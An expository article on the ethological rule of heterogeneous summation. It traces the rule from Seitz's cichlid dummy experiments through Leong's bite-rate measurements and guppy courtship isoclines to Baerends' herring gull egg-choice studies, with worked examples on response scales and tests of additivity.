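# Heterogeneous Summation: When Stimulus Features Add Up in Releasing Behaviour

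## Seitz's rule and what it takes to test it

In ethology, the study of animal behaviour, heterogeneous summation is the rule that each feature of an object adds a fixed amount to the strength of an unlearned response, whatever other features come with it. For example, a male cichlid fish responds to the blue sheen on a rival's flanks, the black stripe at the rival's eye and the beat of the rival's tail. Under the rule, each of these adds its own amount to the strength of the male's fighting response. The features are called "heterogeneous" because they differ in kind. Alfred Seitz, a zoologist who worked with Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of ethology, drew the rule from experiments with cichlids that he published in 1940. Lorenz called it the stimulus-sum rule.

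If the rule is right, the fish's nervous system in effect adds up points for each feature it detects, rather than comparing what the fish sees with a stored picture of a rival. Any object that scores enough points would provoke a fight, however little it looks like a fish.

### Sign stimuli, dummies and the innate releasing mechanism

In the 1930s Lorenz and the Dutch zoologist Nikolaas Tinbergen collected cases in which an animal responds to a small part of what it senses. Tinbergen (1948) reviewed the evidence in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*. Many birds flee from a cardboard silhouette overhead if its neck is short, whatever the shape of its wings and tail. A robin that holds a territory attacks a bare tuft of red breast feathers but ignores a complete stuffed young robin whose breast is still brown. Tinbergen called such a feature a sign stimulus,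 and Lorenz called it a key stimulus. To find the sign stimuli for a response, an experimenter builds a dummy, an artificial model of an animal or an egg, changes its features one at a time and observes how the response changes.

The same object can carry sign stimuli for more than one response. Tinbergen could make a male stickleback fight a model by presenting it head down, or lead it to his nest by presenting it head up. Because each unlearned response depends on its own sign stimuli, Tinbergen inferred that each has its own mechanism in the central nervous system, which he called the innate releasing mechanism.

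Lorenz originally wrote of an innate releasing "schema", which Tinbergen replaced with "mechanism". Ronacher (2019), in *Innate releasing mechanisms and fixed action patterns*, recounts that Lorenz had two images in mind, a neural filter that lets a few relevant stimuli through and a stored template for comparison with sensory input. The change of word matters here because a template and a filter for separate features lead to different expectations. If the animal uses a template, the fit of the whole should count, and a dummy should work better the more it resembles the real thing. Resemblance as such should not matter if the animal filters for separate features.

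The "innate" in the name later drew heavy criticism, much of which Tinbergen conceded, according to *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* (Beer, 2020). How features combine is a separate question, because an animal could add up features whose effects it had learned.

### Seitz's experiments

Lorenz's ethology textbook *Vergleichende Verhaltensforschung* (1978) gives the fullest description of the experiments. Seitz hoped to find a constant relation between the strength of a stimulus and the strength of the response. He showed simplified models with features of a rival male to males of *Astatotilapia strigigena*, a cichlid in which the sexes differ in appearance. To his and Lorenz's surprise, how much a model looked like a fish to a human made no difference to its effect. A plain, colourless block of Plasticine on a glass rod had a strong effect when Seitz twisted the rod between his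 fingers to make the block imitate a beating tail.

He then added features to such blocks and noted which of them made the response stronger. The outline of a fish did next to nothing. The features that counted were these:

- an eye with its black cross-stripe;
- spread vertical fins with a red border above and a black one below;
- a blue sheen on the flanks;
- a tall, flat side turned towards the male;
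- the tail beat;
- the ramming thrust of an attacker, which Seitz imitated by touching the fish with a thin glass rod.

In Tinbergen's summary of the 1940 paper, by contrast, a male fights crude dummies "provided that" they are flat from side to side and so offer him a large surface, have a silver or blue gloss, and carry bright spots, the "jewels". Read literally, this means that a dummy lacking any one of these features should not provoke fighting at all. In Lorenz's version, a block with no colour does well if it moves in the right way, so colour is dispensable. Tinbergen was compressing a long paper into a few lines and may have meant only to list what helps. But a set of requirements is a different mechanism from a sum, and telling them apart takes dummies that lack one feature at a time.

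The males' responses were graded. A mildly roused male places himself parallel to the opponent and displays his broad side. When more strongly roused, he adds a tail beat, and he may also turn from the broadside display to threaten the opponent head on. Seitz and Lorenz at first took these for separate behaviours and later for steps of one response. Lorenz gives several reasons for the change. The steps follow each other so reliably that Seitz, when he showed fish fights to students in Königsberg, could announce each movement a good second before the fish made it. A fish on one step often makes a slight movement towards the next. Readiness for all the steps also rises and falls together, so on a day when even the weakest step takes a strong stimulus, nothing brings out the strongest.

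Seitz's trials were hard to interpret because a dummy had its full effect only once, and the same male responded more weakly at the second showing. Lorenz gives the example of a male that meets a matt grey block with parallel display and a tail beat, but at the next showing gives only the parallel display. If the experimenter then swaps the grey block for a shiny blue one, the tail beat returns. The response in each trial therefore depended on two unknowns, the effect of the dummy and the male's momentary readiness to fight. To separate them, Seitz followed each dummy immediately with the strongest stimulus he had, a live male in fighting mood, and used the response to the live male to estimate how much readiness the first trial had left. Lorenz calls this the method of double quantification.

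Lorenz reports that, with readiness taken into account in this way, the effect of every dummy equalled the sum of the effects of its features, and each feature had the same effect in every combination. This is the strict form of the rule of heterogeneous summation.

Seitz also tested a male that had grown up in isolation. It fought in response to the same features as normal males did, and Tinbergen took this as proof that the mechanism for fighting is unlearned, though the evidence came from only one fish. The isolated male also courted very simple models, even a silvery ball, whereas normal males never courted any model, however accurate. Experience had evidently made the normal males more selective. In 1942 Seitz published similar work on the jewel fish, *Hemichromis bimaculatus*, in which both sexes turn red for breeding and tell each other apart by movement. A male erects and displays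 his fins. A female also displays at first, but then has to "break down" into a submissive attitude before a male accepts her. Such a sequence is harder to describe as a sum, because the order of the parts may matter as well as their presence.

### How Lorenz and Tinbergen took the rule up

Lorenz treated summation as a general property of innate releasing mechanisms. In 1978 he wrote that nearly all those analysed so far respond to several simple features that act independently and whose effects add. He knew of two exceptions, in each of which a single, rather complicated configuration releases the behaviour. Jackdaws make a rattling attack on any creature carrying something black and floppy, as Lorenz learned when he pulled wet black swimming trunks out of his pocket in front of his birds. A male jumping spider pounces on a small black object that stands on short, straight legs and courts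 one whose legs arch up from the body before bending down. Lorenz thought summation also applied to people's responses to babies and puppies, with endearing features such as a high round forehead, large eyes and short thick limbs adding in the same way. He regarded the rule as fully confirmed by Walter Heiligenberg and his colleague Leong, who measured the bite rates of cichlids.

Tinbergen tested features by setting them against each other. Nestling blackbirds gape towards the head of the parent that feeds them, and he wanted to know which features they use to recognise it. They gape at the nearer of two sticks at the same height, the higher of two touching cardboard discs of equal size, and the smaller of two unequal discs at the same height. Tinbergen then joined a small disc to a large one and turned the dummy so that the small disc slid down the edge of the large one. At a certain angle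 the nestlings stopped gaping at the small disc and gaped at the upper edge of the whole dummy. When Ilse Prechtl made the small disc nearer as well as smaller, in unpublished work that Lorenz describes, the nestlings kept gaping at it much further down.

This experiment usefully measures the effects of size and nearness on the same scale, the distance a "head" can sink before the nestlings desert it. Size and nearness together let it sink further than either does alone. But Lorenz gives no angles, and "much further" is too vague to show whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate ones. The experiment also concerns where a nestling points its gape, which need not follow the same rule as how strongly it gapes.

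By 1976 the rule was part of the standard account. In a lecture that year, *The Significance of Colour Patterns in Fish*, Baerends explained that the effect of a dummy depends less on its completeness than on the summed value of its features. He added that the discovery had surprised people because nobody had recognised this way of identifying objects in human beings. He also cautioned that in the first stickleback experiments the researchers moved the models by hand, with only rough standardisation, and that their counting fell short of the standards ethologists later adopted.

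### What Seitz did not measure

Seitz's evidence has its own weaknesses. According to Lorenz, Seitz recorded which step a male reached on the scale from broadside display upwards. This scale ranks the responses but doesn't measure the distances between them. The distance from parallel display to tail beat might be larger or smaller than the distance from tail beat to an attack, so it is unclear what it means for two effects to add up to a third. Lorenz describes the features as very unequal in effect but gives no number for any of them.

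The response to the live rival is also a rough gauge of readiness. It comes after the male has used up some of his readiness on the dummy, and it is measured on the same scale as the response that Seitz wanted to correct. Baerends described a better gauge, which he and his colleagues had found in the guppy. A male guppy's black markings change with his tendency to mate, so an observer can judge his state before the test starts. The researchers waited until a courting male showed a particular pattern, then suddenly presented him with a female of known size in a glass tube. Larger females were stronger stimuli, and the same act of courtship could come from a strong tendency and a weak stimulus or from a weak tendency and a strong stimulus. Seitz had inferred this trade-off between inner readiness and outer stimulus, and the guppy's markings provided a separate measure of readiness.

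In 1949, after Seitz's work, Heinz Prechtl found a further problem while studying nestling chaffinches, which gape when the rim of the nest shakes, when they hear a high peep or when they see the parent fly in. Once he had exhausted the response with one kind of stimulus, another kind still worked, so part of the fatigue is specific to the stimulus and not to the movement. In the test with the grey and blue blocks, the male's tail beat may therefore have come back because blue added to his excitation, or because he had tired of the grey block in particular and the blue one was new. Lorenz judges that stimulus-specific fatigue was too small in Seitz's fish to matter, and remarks that one is tempted to thank God that he and Seitz knew nothing of it at the time. He cites no measurement on the fish to support this judgement.

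A pause between trials might have shown whether the fish were responding to a block's colour or to its novelty. Ludwig Franzisket cut the medulla of frogs so that they still breathed but no longer moved their legs spontaneously. Such a frog will wipe an irritation off its back with its toes. After 50 to 80 wipes at ten-second intervals, irritating the same patch of skin no longer triggered wiping, but irritating a different patch or waiting half an hour restored the response. The capacity for the wiping movement itself took days to recover. If fish recover at similar speeds, a male that beats his tail at a blue block half an hour after meeting a grey one is responding to the blue and not to the novelty.

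### One formula, three claims

The rule is easy to write down:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is the amount of one feature. It may be 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", or a quantity such as the area of blue on a flank. Each w is the weight of that feature, the amount that one unit of it adds to or subtracts from the total score, V. A full statement of the rule also needs a function relating the score to the response, R = f(V), where R is what the experimenter records and f rises as V rises. Seitz and Lorenz did not specify f, which caused much of the later difficulty.

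People who cite the rule often have one of three different claims in mind.

**Each feature works alone.** The robin's tuft of feathers is a case. Red without a bird attached is enough to provoke an attack.

**One feature can make up for the lack of another.** Seitz's colourless block is evidence for this, since the right movement made up for its missing colour. Lorenz (1937), in *The Companion in the Bird's World*, used the tick as an example of a response to a very simple combination of stimuli. It bites any object that smells of butyric acid and is about 37 degrees Celsius. Unlike Seitz's animals, the tick needs both features, and extra warmth does not make up for a missing smell.

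**The effects add exactly.** A feature raises the score by the same amount whatever else is present. The formula expresses this claim, which Lorenz attributed to Seitz.

Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others. If an animal responds only to the strongest feature in view, each feature works alone and a missing feature can be replaced by another of equal strength, but two features together have no more effect than the stronger one by itself. If an animal instead adds features exactly but attacks only when the total reaches 3, two features with a weight of 2 each will release a full attack together, though neither will release any attack alone.

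### The two-by-two test

The simplest experiment that bears on exact addition uses two features and four dummies. One dummy has neither feature, one has only the first, one has only the second, and one has both. If the effects add on the scale of measurement, then

R(both) = R(first alone) + R(second alone) − R(neither).

Suppose a male bites the bare dummy 2 times a minute, the dummy with a blue flank 5 times, and the dummy with an eye stripe 4 times. Blue adds 3 bites and the stripe adds 2, so if the effects add, the dummy with both should draw 7. Ten bites would point to an interaction in which the features reinforce each other, and five to one in which they interfere with each other. Without the bare dummy, an experimenter would add 5 and 4, expect 9 bites, and mistake an additive 7 for a shortfall, because that sum counts the effect of the dummy itself twice.

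Tinbergen's stickleback work included all four combinations needed for such a test. He showed red-bellied and neutral-coloured models, each in both the horizontal swimming position and the head-down posture of a threatening male. Red models had more effect than neutral ones, and the threatening posture strengthened the effect of both. This rules out one way the rule could fail, in which posture matters only when the model is red. But Tinbergen's account of the test gives only the direction of the differences, not their size, so it cannot show whether the effects of red and posture add.

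### The problem of the response scale

Even with good numbers in all four cells, the test can mislead, because its answer depends on the response scale, the unit in which the experimenter measures. A worked example makes this plain. Suppose that an animal adds features exactly as the formula requires, and that the experimenter records the percentage of trials in which it attacks. A percentage cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100, so the link between score and response has to flatten out at both ends. A common choice for such a link is the logistic function,

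p = 1 / (1 + e^(−V)),

which is steep in the middle, where p is near 50%, and shallow near 0 and 100%. Let each of two features add 2 to the score. The table gives the percentage of attacks for three animals that differ only in the score that the bare dummy receives.

| Score of the bare dummy | Neither feature | One feature | Both features | Prediction from adding percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
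| −3 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 73.1% | about 49% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% | about 126% |

The animal follows the same rule with the same weights in every row, but an experimenter who adds percentages would draw different conclusions depending on the baseline. From a baseline of −3, one feature raises the score to −1 and increases attacks by about 22 percentage points. Adding two such gains to the initial 4.7% gives about 49%, but the dummy with both features draws attacks in 73.1% of trials, so the experimenter would report synergy. From a baseline of 0, one feature adds 38 points and the other only 10 more, so the experimenter would report that the features saturate the response. From a baseline of −2, the percentages happen to add perfectly.

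The baseline may shift with the animal's readiness, which in Seitz's fish fell from one trial to the next and rose after days without a fight. If readiness adds to the score, a rested male and a tired one could give opposite results for the same pair of features, and two laboratories could disagree about summation because one tested its fish more often.

The opposite error is also possible, because effects that add in percentages can interact in the underlying score. Suppose an animal attacks in 10% of trials with the bare dummy, 30% with either feature alone and 50% with both. Each feature adds 20 percentage points, so the effects add exactly. The inverse logistic function converts these percentages to scores of about −2.20, −0.85 and 0. The first feature raises the score by 1.35 and the second by only 0.85, so the features interact on that scale.

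Counts raise the same question as percentages. If a male bites the bare dummy 2 times a minute, a dummy with either feature alone 4 times and a dummy with both 8 times, adding the two increases predicts 6 bites, so 8 looks like synergy. On a logarithmic scale, each feature adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, because it always doubles the rate. The right scale depends on how excitation turns into behaviour, which cannot be determined from these four rates. Few researchers tackled this link directly, but Eberhard Curio did so for mobbing birds in *The functional organization of anti-predator behaviour in the pied flycatcher* (1975), deriving a function that relates measured response strength to the motivation behind it.

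### What a fair test needs

One remedy is to fix the scale in advance, because a researcher who chooses it after seeing the results can make almost any two-by-two table additive. If each feature strengthens the response both with and without the other, the researcher can score the bare dummy 0, give the two single-feature dummies any positive scores in the order of their responses, and give the dummy with both features the sum of those two scores. These scores add perfectly and preserve the order of the four responses. With a free choice of scale, a two-by-two experiment can therefore refute addition only when a feature strengthens the response in one setting and has no effect or weakens it in the other. A scale fixed beforehand has to come from other evidence, such as the way the response grows with the amount of a single feature, or a scale that has already worked for other pairs of features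 in the same animal. Larger designs also help, because one scale then has to fit many combinations at once.

The alternative is to use only the order of responses, meaning which of two dummies is more effective. Suppose an animal responds equally to a dummy with feature A and a dummy with feature B, so A and B have the same score. The experimenter then adds feature C to both. If the effects add, both scores rise by the same amount and the dummies remain equally effective. This holds for any relation in which response rises with score. If the animal now prefers one dummy, C interacts with A or B, and no change of scale will remove the interaction. Showing the dummies side by side also keeps the animal's readiness the same for both, which removes Seitz's second unknown. Tinbergen's blackbirds made choices of this kind, and Baerends later took a similar approach with herring gulls, trading features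 of an egg against each other.

Inequalities will serve when exact matches are hard to find. Let feature A come in three amounts that contribute a₁, a₂ and a₃ to the score, and let feature B come in three amounts that contribute b₁, b₂ and b₃. Suppose that the animal prefers the dummy with a₁ and b₂ to the one with a₂ and b₁, and also prefers the dummy with a₂ and b₃ to the one with a₃ and b₂. If contributions add, then

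a₁ + b₂ > a₂ + b₁ and a₂ + b₃ > a₃ + b₂.

Adding the two lines and cancelling a₂ and b₂, which occur on both sides, leaves

a₁ + b₃ > a₃ + b₁.

So exact addition requires the animal to prefer the dummy with a₁ and b₃ to the one with a₃ and b₁. If it reliably prefers the other dummy, the features don't add exactly on any scale.

Both approaches need responses from the middle of the animal's range. Two dummies that each draw an attack in 98% of trials will look equal even if their scores are far apart, and so will two that rarely draw one. The dummies must also be presented in a varied order, with pauses long enough for the animal to recover from the last one, or fatigue will be mistaken for an effect of the features.

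## Attack rates in a cichlid fish

Nearly thirty years after Seitz, C.-Y. Leong's experiment on another cichlid provided the quantitative data that Seitz's work lacked. Leong did the experiment at Seewiesen in Bavaria, where Lorenz directed the institute, and published it in 1969. Walter Heiligenberg, a behavioural physiologist later known for his research on electric fish, suggested the problem and guided the work. The fish was *Haplochromis burtoni*, now called *Astatotilapia burtoni*, which puts it in the same genus as one of the species Seitz used.

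### What the male sees and what he bites

A male of this species changes colour with his social rank. Whitaker et al. (2021) describe the dominant male as bright blue or yellow, with several black stripes across the forehead, a black bar across the face known as the eye-bar, and a red patch at the shoulder. Leong called the patch orange and placed it above the pectoral fins. The female leaves with the eggs and broods them in her mouth, while the male defends his territory and tries to attract the next female. In many fishes that breed this way, Baerends explains, males hold small, adjoining territories, so a male has rivals in view much of the time.

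Leong made 15 dummies that combined the shape of a male with different parts of a male's colouring, showed them to males, and measured how each dummy changed the males' readiness to attack, in bites per minute.

In Heiligenberg's method, the male shares his tank with small fish and from time to time bites them, not the dummy. The rate of these attacks measures his readiness to attack, and the dummy serves only to raise or lower that rate. Heiligenberg and Kramer (1972), in *Aggressiveness as a function of external stimulation*, used small blinded fish as the targets, presumably to keep them from fleeing the male's threats and disturbing the count.

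This method has two advantages over Seitz's. A rate has equal units, unlike Seitz's scale of displays. And because the male is already biting before the dummy appears, the experimenter can detect a marking that reduces his readiness to attack. Such a marking would have no visible effect on a male that was already ignoring the dummy.

The drawback is that the method measures the male's general readiness to attack. A marking that made him attack its bearer, without making him readier to attack other fish, would appear to have no effect.

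### Two markings that count

Leong found that only two of a territorial male's colour markings, the eye-bar (the vertical part of the head pattern) and the orange patch, changed the rate of biting. Leong detected no effect from the rest of the head pattern or from the colours of the body and fins. Seitz's list of effective features included a blue sheen on the flanks and coloured borders on the fins. The two lists may differ because the species differ, or because Seitz watched what the male did to the dummy itself.

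The eye-bar without the patch raised the rate by 2.79 bites per minute, and the patch without the bar lowered it by 1.77. A dummy with both raised it by 1.08. Leong treated this as the sum of the two separate effects, although they add up to 1.02. The difference is about one bite every 17 minutes.

The table shows the changes in bites per minute, assuming that a dummy with neither marking does not change the rate.

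| | No patch | Orange patch | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No eye-bar** | 0 (assumed) | −1.77 | −1.77 |
| **Eye-bar** | +2.79 | +1.08 | −1.71 |
| **Effect of the eye-bar** | +2.79 | +2.85 | |

The eye-bar raises the attack rate and the patch lowers it, each by nearly the same amount whether or not the other is present, as the strict form of Seitz's rule requires.

The agreement between the observed and predicted values is stronger evidence for addition if the bite counts vary little. If each of the three measured changes has an independent standard error of 0.5 bites per minute, the difference between the observed and predicted values has a standard error of about 0.87 (0.5 times the square root of 3). The 95% interval for the interaction then runs from about −1.6 to +1.8, which includes an interaction as large as the entire effect of the orange patch. With errors this large,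 a gap as small as 0.06 would be due in good part to luck. With a standard error of 0.1 for each change, the interval would shrink to about −0.3 to +0.4, and the case for addition would be strong.

Multiplication is the obvious rival to addition, since the choice of response scale decides which of them a set of rates seems to favour. If each marking multiplied the rate by a fixed factor, the prediction for the dummy with both markings would depend on how often the male was biting beforehand. Let that rate be b. The bar multiplies it by (b + 2.79)/b and the patch by (b − 1.77)/b, so both together should change the rate by

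1.02 − 4.94/b.

If the effects multiply, a male that bites 5 times a minute beforehand should increase his rate by only 0.03 bites a minute, and Leong's figure of 1.08 would be clear evidence against multiplication. For a male that bites 20 times a minute, the predicted increase is 0.77, and distinguishing that from the 1.02 predicted by addition takes much more accurate counts.

Leong's result also covers only one pair of markings, because only two had any effect. The 15 dummies cannot rule out every effect that depends on a combination, since four markings that are each present or absent already give 16 combinations, before any change of form. Fin colour, for instance, might matter only on a dummy with the eye-bar and without the patch, and an experiment that lacked that dummy would miss it.

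### A marking that subtracts

The orange patch has a negative weight in the formula for the rule, so adding a feature can reduce the response. This is easy to miss in Seitz's rule because the features in his summary all helped to release fighting. In Leong's experiments, the dummy with only the eye-bar raised the attack rate more than two and a half times as much as the dummy with both markings, though the dummy with both looked more like a real male. If the fish had compared the dummies with a stored picture of a rival, the one with both markings would have raised the rate more. The result fits a sum with a negative term, which also implies that no real male showing his patch can raise the rate as much as the dummy with only the eye-bar.

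Leong suggested that the two markings together keep the attack readiness of males in a colony within limits, and that conspicuous markings in other cichlids may do the same. This is plausible for a fish that lives among rivals. If each neighbour showed only the bar, he would raise the others' attack rate by 2.79 bites a minute instead of 1.08, and they would spend more time attacking whatever was near. But the experiment measured how males responded to markings on a dummy and did not compare colonies with and without the patch, so the proposed function remains a conjecture.

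These markings change with a male's circumstances. If a male can fade his eye-bar while his patch stays bright, then on Leong's figures his effect on a neighbour's attack rate would change from +1.08 to −1.77, so he would go from mildly provoking the neighbour to calming it.

### The angle of the eye-bar

The effect of the eye-bar on attack rate depends on its angle as well as its presence. In *The angular orientation of the black eye-bar in Haplochromis burtoni*, Heiligenberg, Kramer and Schulz (1972) varied the angle at which the bar crossed the head of the dummy. The bar raised the attack rate most when it ran parallel to the profile of the forehead, and its effect shrank as it approached a right angle to the forehead.

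They then presented the dummies both horizontally and head down. Tilting a dummy changes the direction of the bar in the water but not its angle to the body. If the male responded to a black line at a particular slope in his field of view, the tilt should have changed which bar worked best. It did not, and the effect still depended on the angle between bar and body.

The eye-bar is therefore a configurational feature. The male's nervous system has to relate the bar to the line of the forehead before adding its effect to the sum. In his 1976 lecture, Baerends argued more generally that a feature's value depends on its size, intensity and place on the model, and that dependence on place implies sensitivity to what he called "Gestalt" aspects, meaning the arrangement of the whole.

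This does not refute the rule, but the x for the eye-bar must be a quantity that is large for a bar parallel to the forehead and small for one at right angles to it, rather than 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". The rule then requires that this quantity add to the rest without further adjustment. Anyone who defends the rule in this way has to define the feature first, since otherwise any interaction could be explained away by redefining a feature.

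The same experiment also tested how the effect of body position combines with that of the eye-bar. The head-down position raised the attack rate on its own, much as the threatening posture did in Tinbergen's sticklebacks. Heiligenberg and his colleagues concluded that this effect could be either added to the effect of the eye-bar or multiplied by it.

An invented example shows why addition and multiplication are hard to tell apart. Suppose that bars at three angles on a horizontal dummy raise a male's attack rate by 3, 2 and 1 bites per minute. If tilting the dummy head-down adds 1 bite per minute, these increases become 4, 3 and 2. If it multiplies them by 1.5, they become 4.5, 3 and 1.5. The predictions match for the middle value and differ by half a bite per minute for the other two. The most informative dummy has the bar at right angles to the forehead, where the bar has the least effect.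 If the effects add, tilting this dummy should still produce the full gain from posture, but if they multiply, it should produce almost none.

### Whether addition survived

This work did not refute additivity, and the results for the eye-bar and the patch agreed closely with it. The results for the second pair of factors, the bar and the posture, fitted addition and multiplication equally well. Heiligenberg published again on the interaction of the patterns in 1976, and two years later Lorenz declared the rule fully confirmed. He is unlikely to have said this if the later work had overturned the earlier. But Lorenz had championed the rule for decades, and the confirmation came from his own institute.

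The picture seems more complicated in a close relative, *Astatotilapia calliptera*, whose males carry egg-like spots on the anal fin. Theis, Bosia and colleagues (2015), in *Egg-spot pattern and body size asymmetries influence male aggression*, found that males took account of both body size and egg-spots when attacking, and that the relative impact of each depended on how much the opponents differed in both.

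This does not necessarily contradict fixed weights, because one term's share of the total varies even in a plain sum. If size and egg-spots each have a weight of 1, a size difference of 5 contributes five times as much as an egg-spot difference of 1, while a size difference of 1 contributes the same amount. The summation rule would fail only if a given difference in egg-spots changed the male's response by different amounts at different sizes, measured on a scale chosen beforehand.

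### Readiness that changes over days

The number of bites also depends on what the male has seen over the previous days and weeks. When Heiligenberg and Kramer isolated males from adults of their species for several weeks, the males' readiness to attack fell to a very low level. It recovered within a few days once the males repeatedly met adults again. Dummies resembling a territorial male, shown repeatedly on 10 successive days, also restored it, but it then sank back towards its earlier level with a half-time of 7 days.

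Seitz saw the opposite effect in his males, which became more ready to fight after days without an opponent. The two findings come from different species and different spans of time, so both may be right, but no single correction for time since the last fight would fit both.

With a half-time of 7 days, about 91% of the gain remains after one day, half after a week and a quarter after two weeks, so gains from successive days accumulate. If each day of dummies added the same amount and the gain decayed at this rate throughout, the male's gain after ten days would be about 6.7 times that from a single day. A dummy thus has both a quick and a slow effect, and Heiligenberg later described the releasing and motivating functions of a stimulus as the ends of a spectrum.

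Showing a male one dummy after another over several days also raises his baseline attack rate. This complicates a test of summation, because he is already biting more when he sees the later dummies. Measuring each dummy's effect as a change from the current rate corrects for this if markings add a fixed number of bites. If they multiply the rate, however, the same eye-bar will seem to have a larger effect as the days go by.

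### Female size and male state in the guppy

Baerends, Brouwer and Waterbolk tested this question directly in guppies, studying courtship instead of fighting, and published the experiments in 1955. In his 1976 lecture Baerends described how they measured the male's internal state. They distinguished six black markings that appear and fade on a courting male, then counted how often each common pattern of markings accompanied each of three acts that come progressively later in courtship: an incomplete S-shaped bend of the body, the full bend (called the sigmoid), and an attempt to copulate. They used these counts to order the patterns from a weak tendency to fertilise to a strong one.

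Baerends and his colleagues could read a male's state from his markings and knew the size of the female, so they plotted one against the other and joined the points at which males gave the same display. They did this for three displays: posturing in front of the female, the incomplete sigmoid and the full sigmoid. Baerends called each line an isocline.

If the two factors add, an isocline is a straight line, because the points on it satisfy

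size + state = constant.

If they multiply, the points satisfy

size × state = constant,

and the line is a hyperbola. The guppies' lines looked like hyperbolas. Baerends warned in the same passage that "one should not jump to this conclusion", because the shape depends on how the researcher measures and plots the two variables.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the warning. Suppose that males at states 1, 2 and 4 give the full sigmoid to females of size 12, 6 and 3. The product is 12 each time, so the factors seem to multiply. But the numbers for the states come from a ranking of marking patterns, which gives their order but not the distances between them. If the researcher numbers the same states 0, 6 and 9, the sums are all 12 and the factors seem to add.

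Several isoclines restrict this freedom, because the same labels must work for all of them. Suppose that a more demanding display needs females of size 24, 12 and 6 at the same three states. With the new labels the sums are 24, 18 and 15 instead of being equal, so relabelling fails. Taking logarithms of size and of the original state labels makes both lines straight and parallel, so the isoclines cannot show whether the factors multiply or their logarithms add.

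Leong's finding and the guppy curves can both be right, since they concern different combinations. The markings on a dummy are all external, while the guppy experiment combined an external stimulus with an internal state. One formula covers both:

R = M(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …),

where M is the animal's readiness and R the resulting change in its response. Features add at any given readiness, and readiness multiplies the total. A male twice as ready would respond to Leong's eye-bar with a gain of 5.58 bites a minute, to the patch with a loss of 3.54, and to both with a gain of 2.04, so the sum would still hold. It would hold for averages over males of different readiness as well. Heiligenberg and Kramer's treatment offers a way to test the formula: measure the gain from the eye-bar before and after ten days of dummies. If readiness multiplies, the gain should grow with it, and if readiness only adds,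 the gain should stay the same.

Some changes of state cannot be expressed as a multiplier. Baerends reported a study by Rowland in which male jewel fish directed far more courtship quivering at red dummies than at green ones. Attacks varied greatly between males and between showings, but most males tended to attack the green dummies and sometimes seemed inhibited from attacking red ones. The same colour therefore had very different values for different responses. However, males that had been courting red dummies could come to attack red more than green after they had spawned with a female.

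The weight of red for attack thus changed from negative to positive. A change in readiness cannot explain this if readiness only multiplies the sum, because multiplying by a larger or smaller readiness does not reverse a sign. Competition between attack and courtship could explain it. Red might raise both tendencies, with courtship suppressing attack until the male has spawned. Each response could then still depend on its own sum, and the negative weight measured for attack would result from the conflict between the two.

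## Egg retrieval in the herring gull

When a herring gull finds an egg just outside its nest, it reaches over the egg with its bill and rolls it back in. An experimenter can compare two objects directly by placing both on the rim of the nest and noting which one the gull rolls in first. That object has the higher score, so the comparison requires no scale of response strength. Size, shape, colour and speckling all affect the choice, so experimenters can also combine more features than in Leong's cichlids, which had two effective markings.

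Tinbergen began experiments in a herring gull colony in the dunes near Leiden in the 1930s, with Baerends, then a first-year student, among his helpers. After Tinbergen left for Oxford in 1949, Baerends, by then a professor at Groningen, continued the work with his group over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. Ruwet (1999), in *L’univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, explains that they chose the species to test Lorenz's concepts in the field, including the innate releasing mechanism. They worked in a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling, where Baerends used a wartime bunker as his base. According to the University of Groningen museum's page *Baerends' eggs*, he decorated about 200 dummy eggs and also made glass, square and giant ones.

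Baerends and his colleague Jaap Kruijt presented the main finding in 1973, in a chapter called *Stimulus Selection*. The full results followed in 1982 in *The Herring Gull and its Egg. Part II*, a monograph that Baerends edited with Rudi Drent. Juan Delius, an animal psychologist at Bochum, reviewed the monograph in 1984. He summarised the results, criticised the methods, and called the book very informative but not easy to read.

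### Choosing the next pair

An experimenter with 200 dummies can form 19,900 pairs. According to the encyclopedia entry *Baerends, Gerard Pieter*, the Groningen group ran nearly 1,000 field trials, enough to show about 5% of those pairs once each, so the choice of pairs mattered a great deal.

In the conventional method, mass screening, the experimenter presents the same tests to many birds and counts the responses. The Groningen group instead used sequential tests, choosing each new pair of dummies based on the gull's earlier choices. They described this as "playing chess with the gulls". If a gull rolled in a large brown dummy before a small green one, the next pair might contain a slightly smaller brown dummy, and so on until the gull took the green one first.

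The sequence saves trials because the experimenter learns little from a badly matched pair. Suppose that the chance p of choosing the first dummy is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. One trial then gives p(1 − p) of statistical information about this difference. That equals 0.25 when the gull is equally likely to choose either dummy, but only 0.0475 when it chooses one 95% of the time. One trial with the well-matched pair therefore gives about as much information as five with the badly matched pair. As in Tinbergen's blackbird tests, showing both dummies at once also keeps the bird's readiness the same for both.

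### Measuring colour in units of size

A choice between a green dummy and a brown one shows which the gull prefers but not how strongly. Baerends and Kruijt measured the strength of the preference by finding the size difference that would cancel it. They used a reference series of dummies that had the same natural colouring and differed only in size.

A gull often favours one side of the nest rim, whatever lies there, so Baerends and Kruijt first had to measure this preference. They put a larger dummy egg on the side the gull neglected and increased its size until the gull chose it. The ratio of the two dummies' sizes at that point gave the strength of the preference. They could then replace one dummy with another of a different colour and see how far the ratio at which the gull switched had moved.

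The following example uses invented numbers. A gull favours the left side. When both dummies are brown, it switches to the right one only when that dummy is 1.25 times as long as the left one, so the left side is worth a factor of 1.25 in length. The experimenter then puts a green dummy of normal size on the right and varies the length of a brown dummy on the left. The gull is undecided when the brown dummy is 1.12 times the normal length. Because the brown dummy is on the favoured side, it would have to be 1.12 × 1.25 = 1.40 times the normal length to match the green one without that advantage. Green is therefore worth a 40% increase in length.

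The same procedure can measure dense speckling, or any other feature, in the same unit. Suppose that dense speckling on a brown dummy has the same effect as making the dummy 1.20 times as long. If features add, and if the score for size rises by equal steps for equal ratios of length, each feature should multiply the matching size by the same factor whatever other features the dummy has. The table gives the length of the brown reference dummy that should then match each test dummy, with 1.00 as the normal length.

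| Test dummy | Length of the test dummy | Length of the matching reference dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Green, normal speckling | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Brown, dense speckling | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Green, dense speckling | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| Green, dense speckling | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Green, dense speckling | 1.50 | 2.52 |

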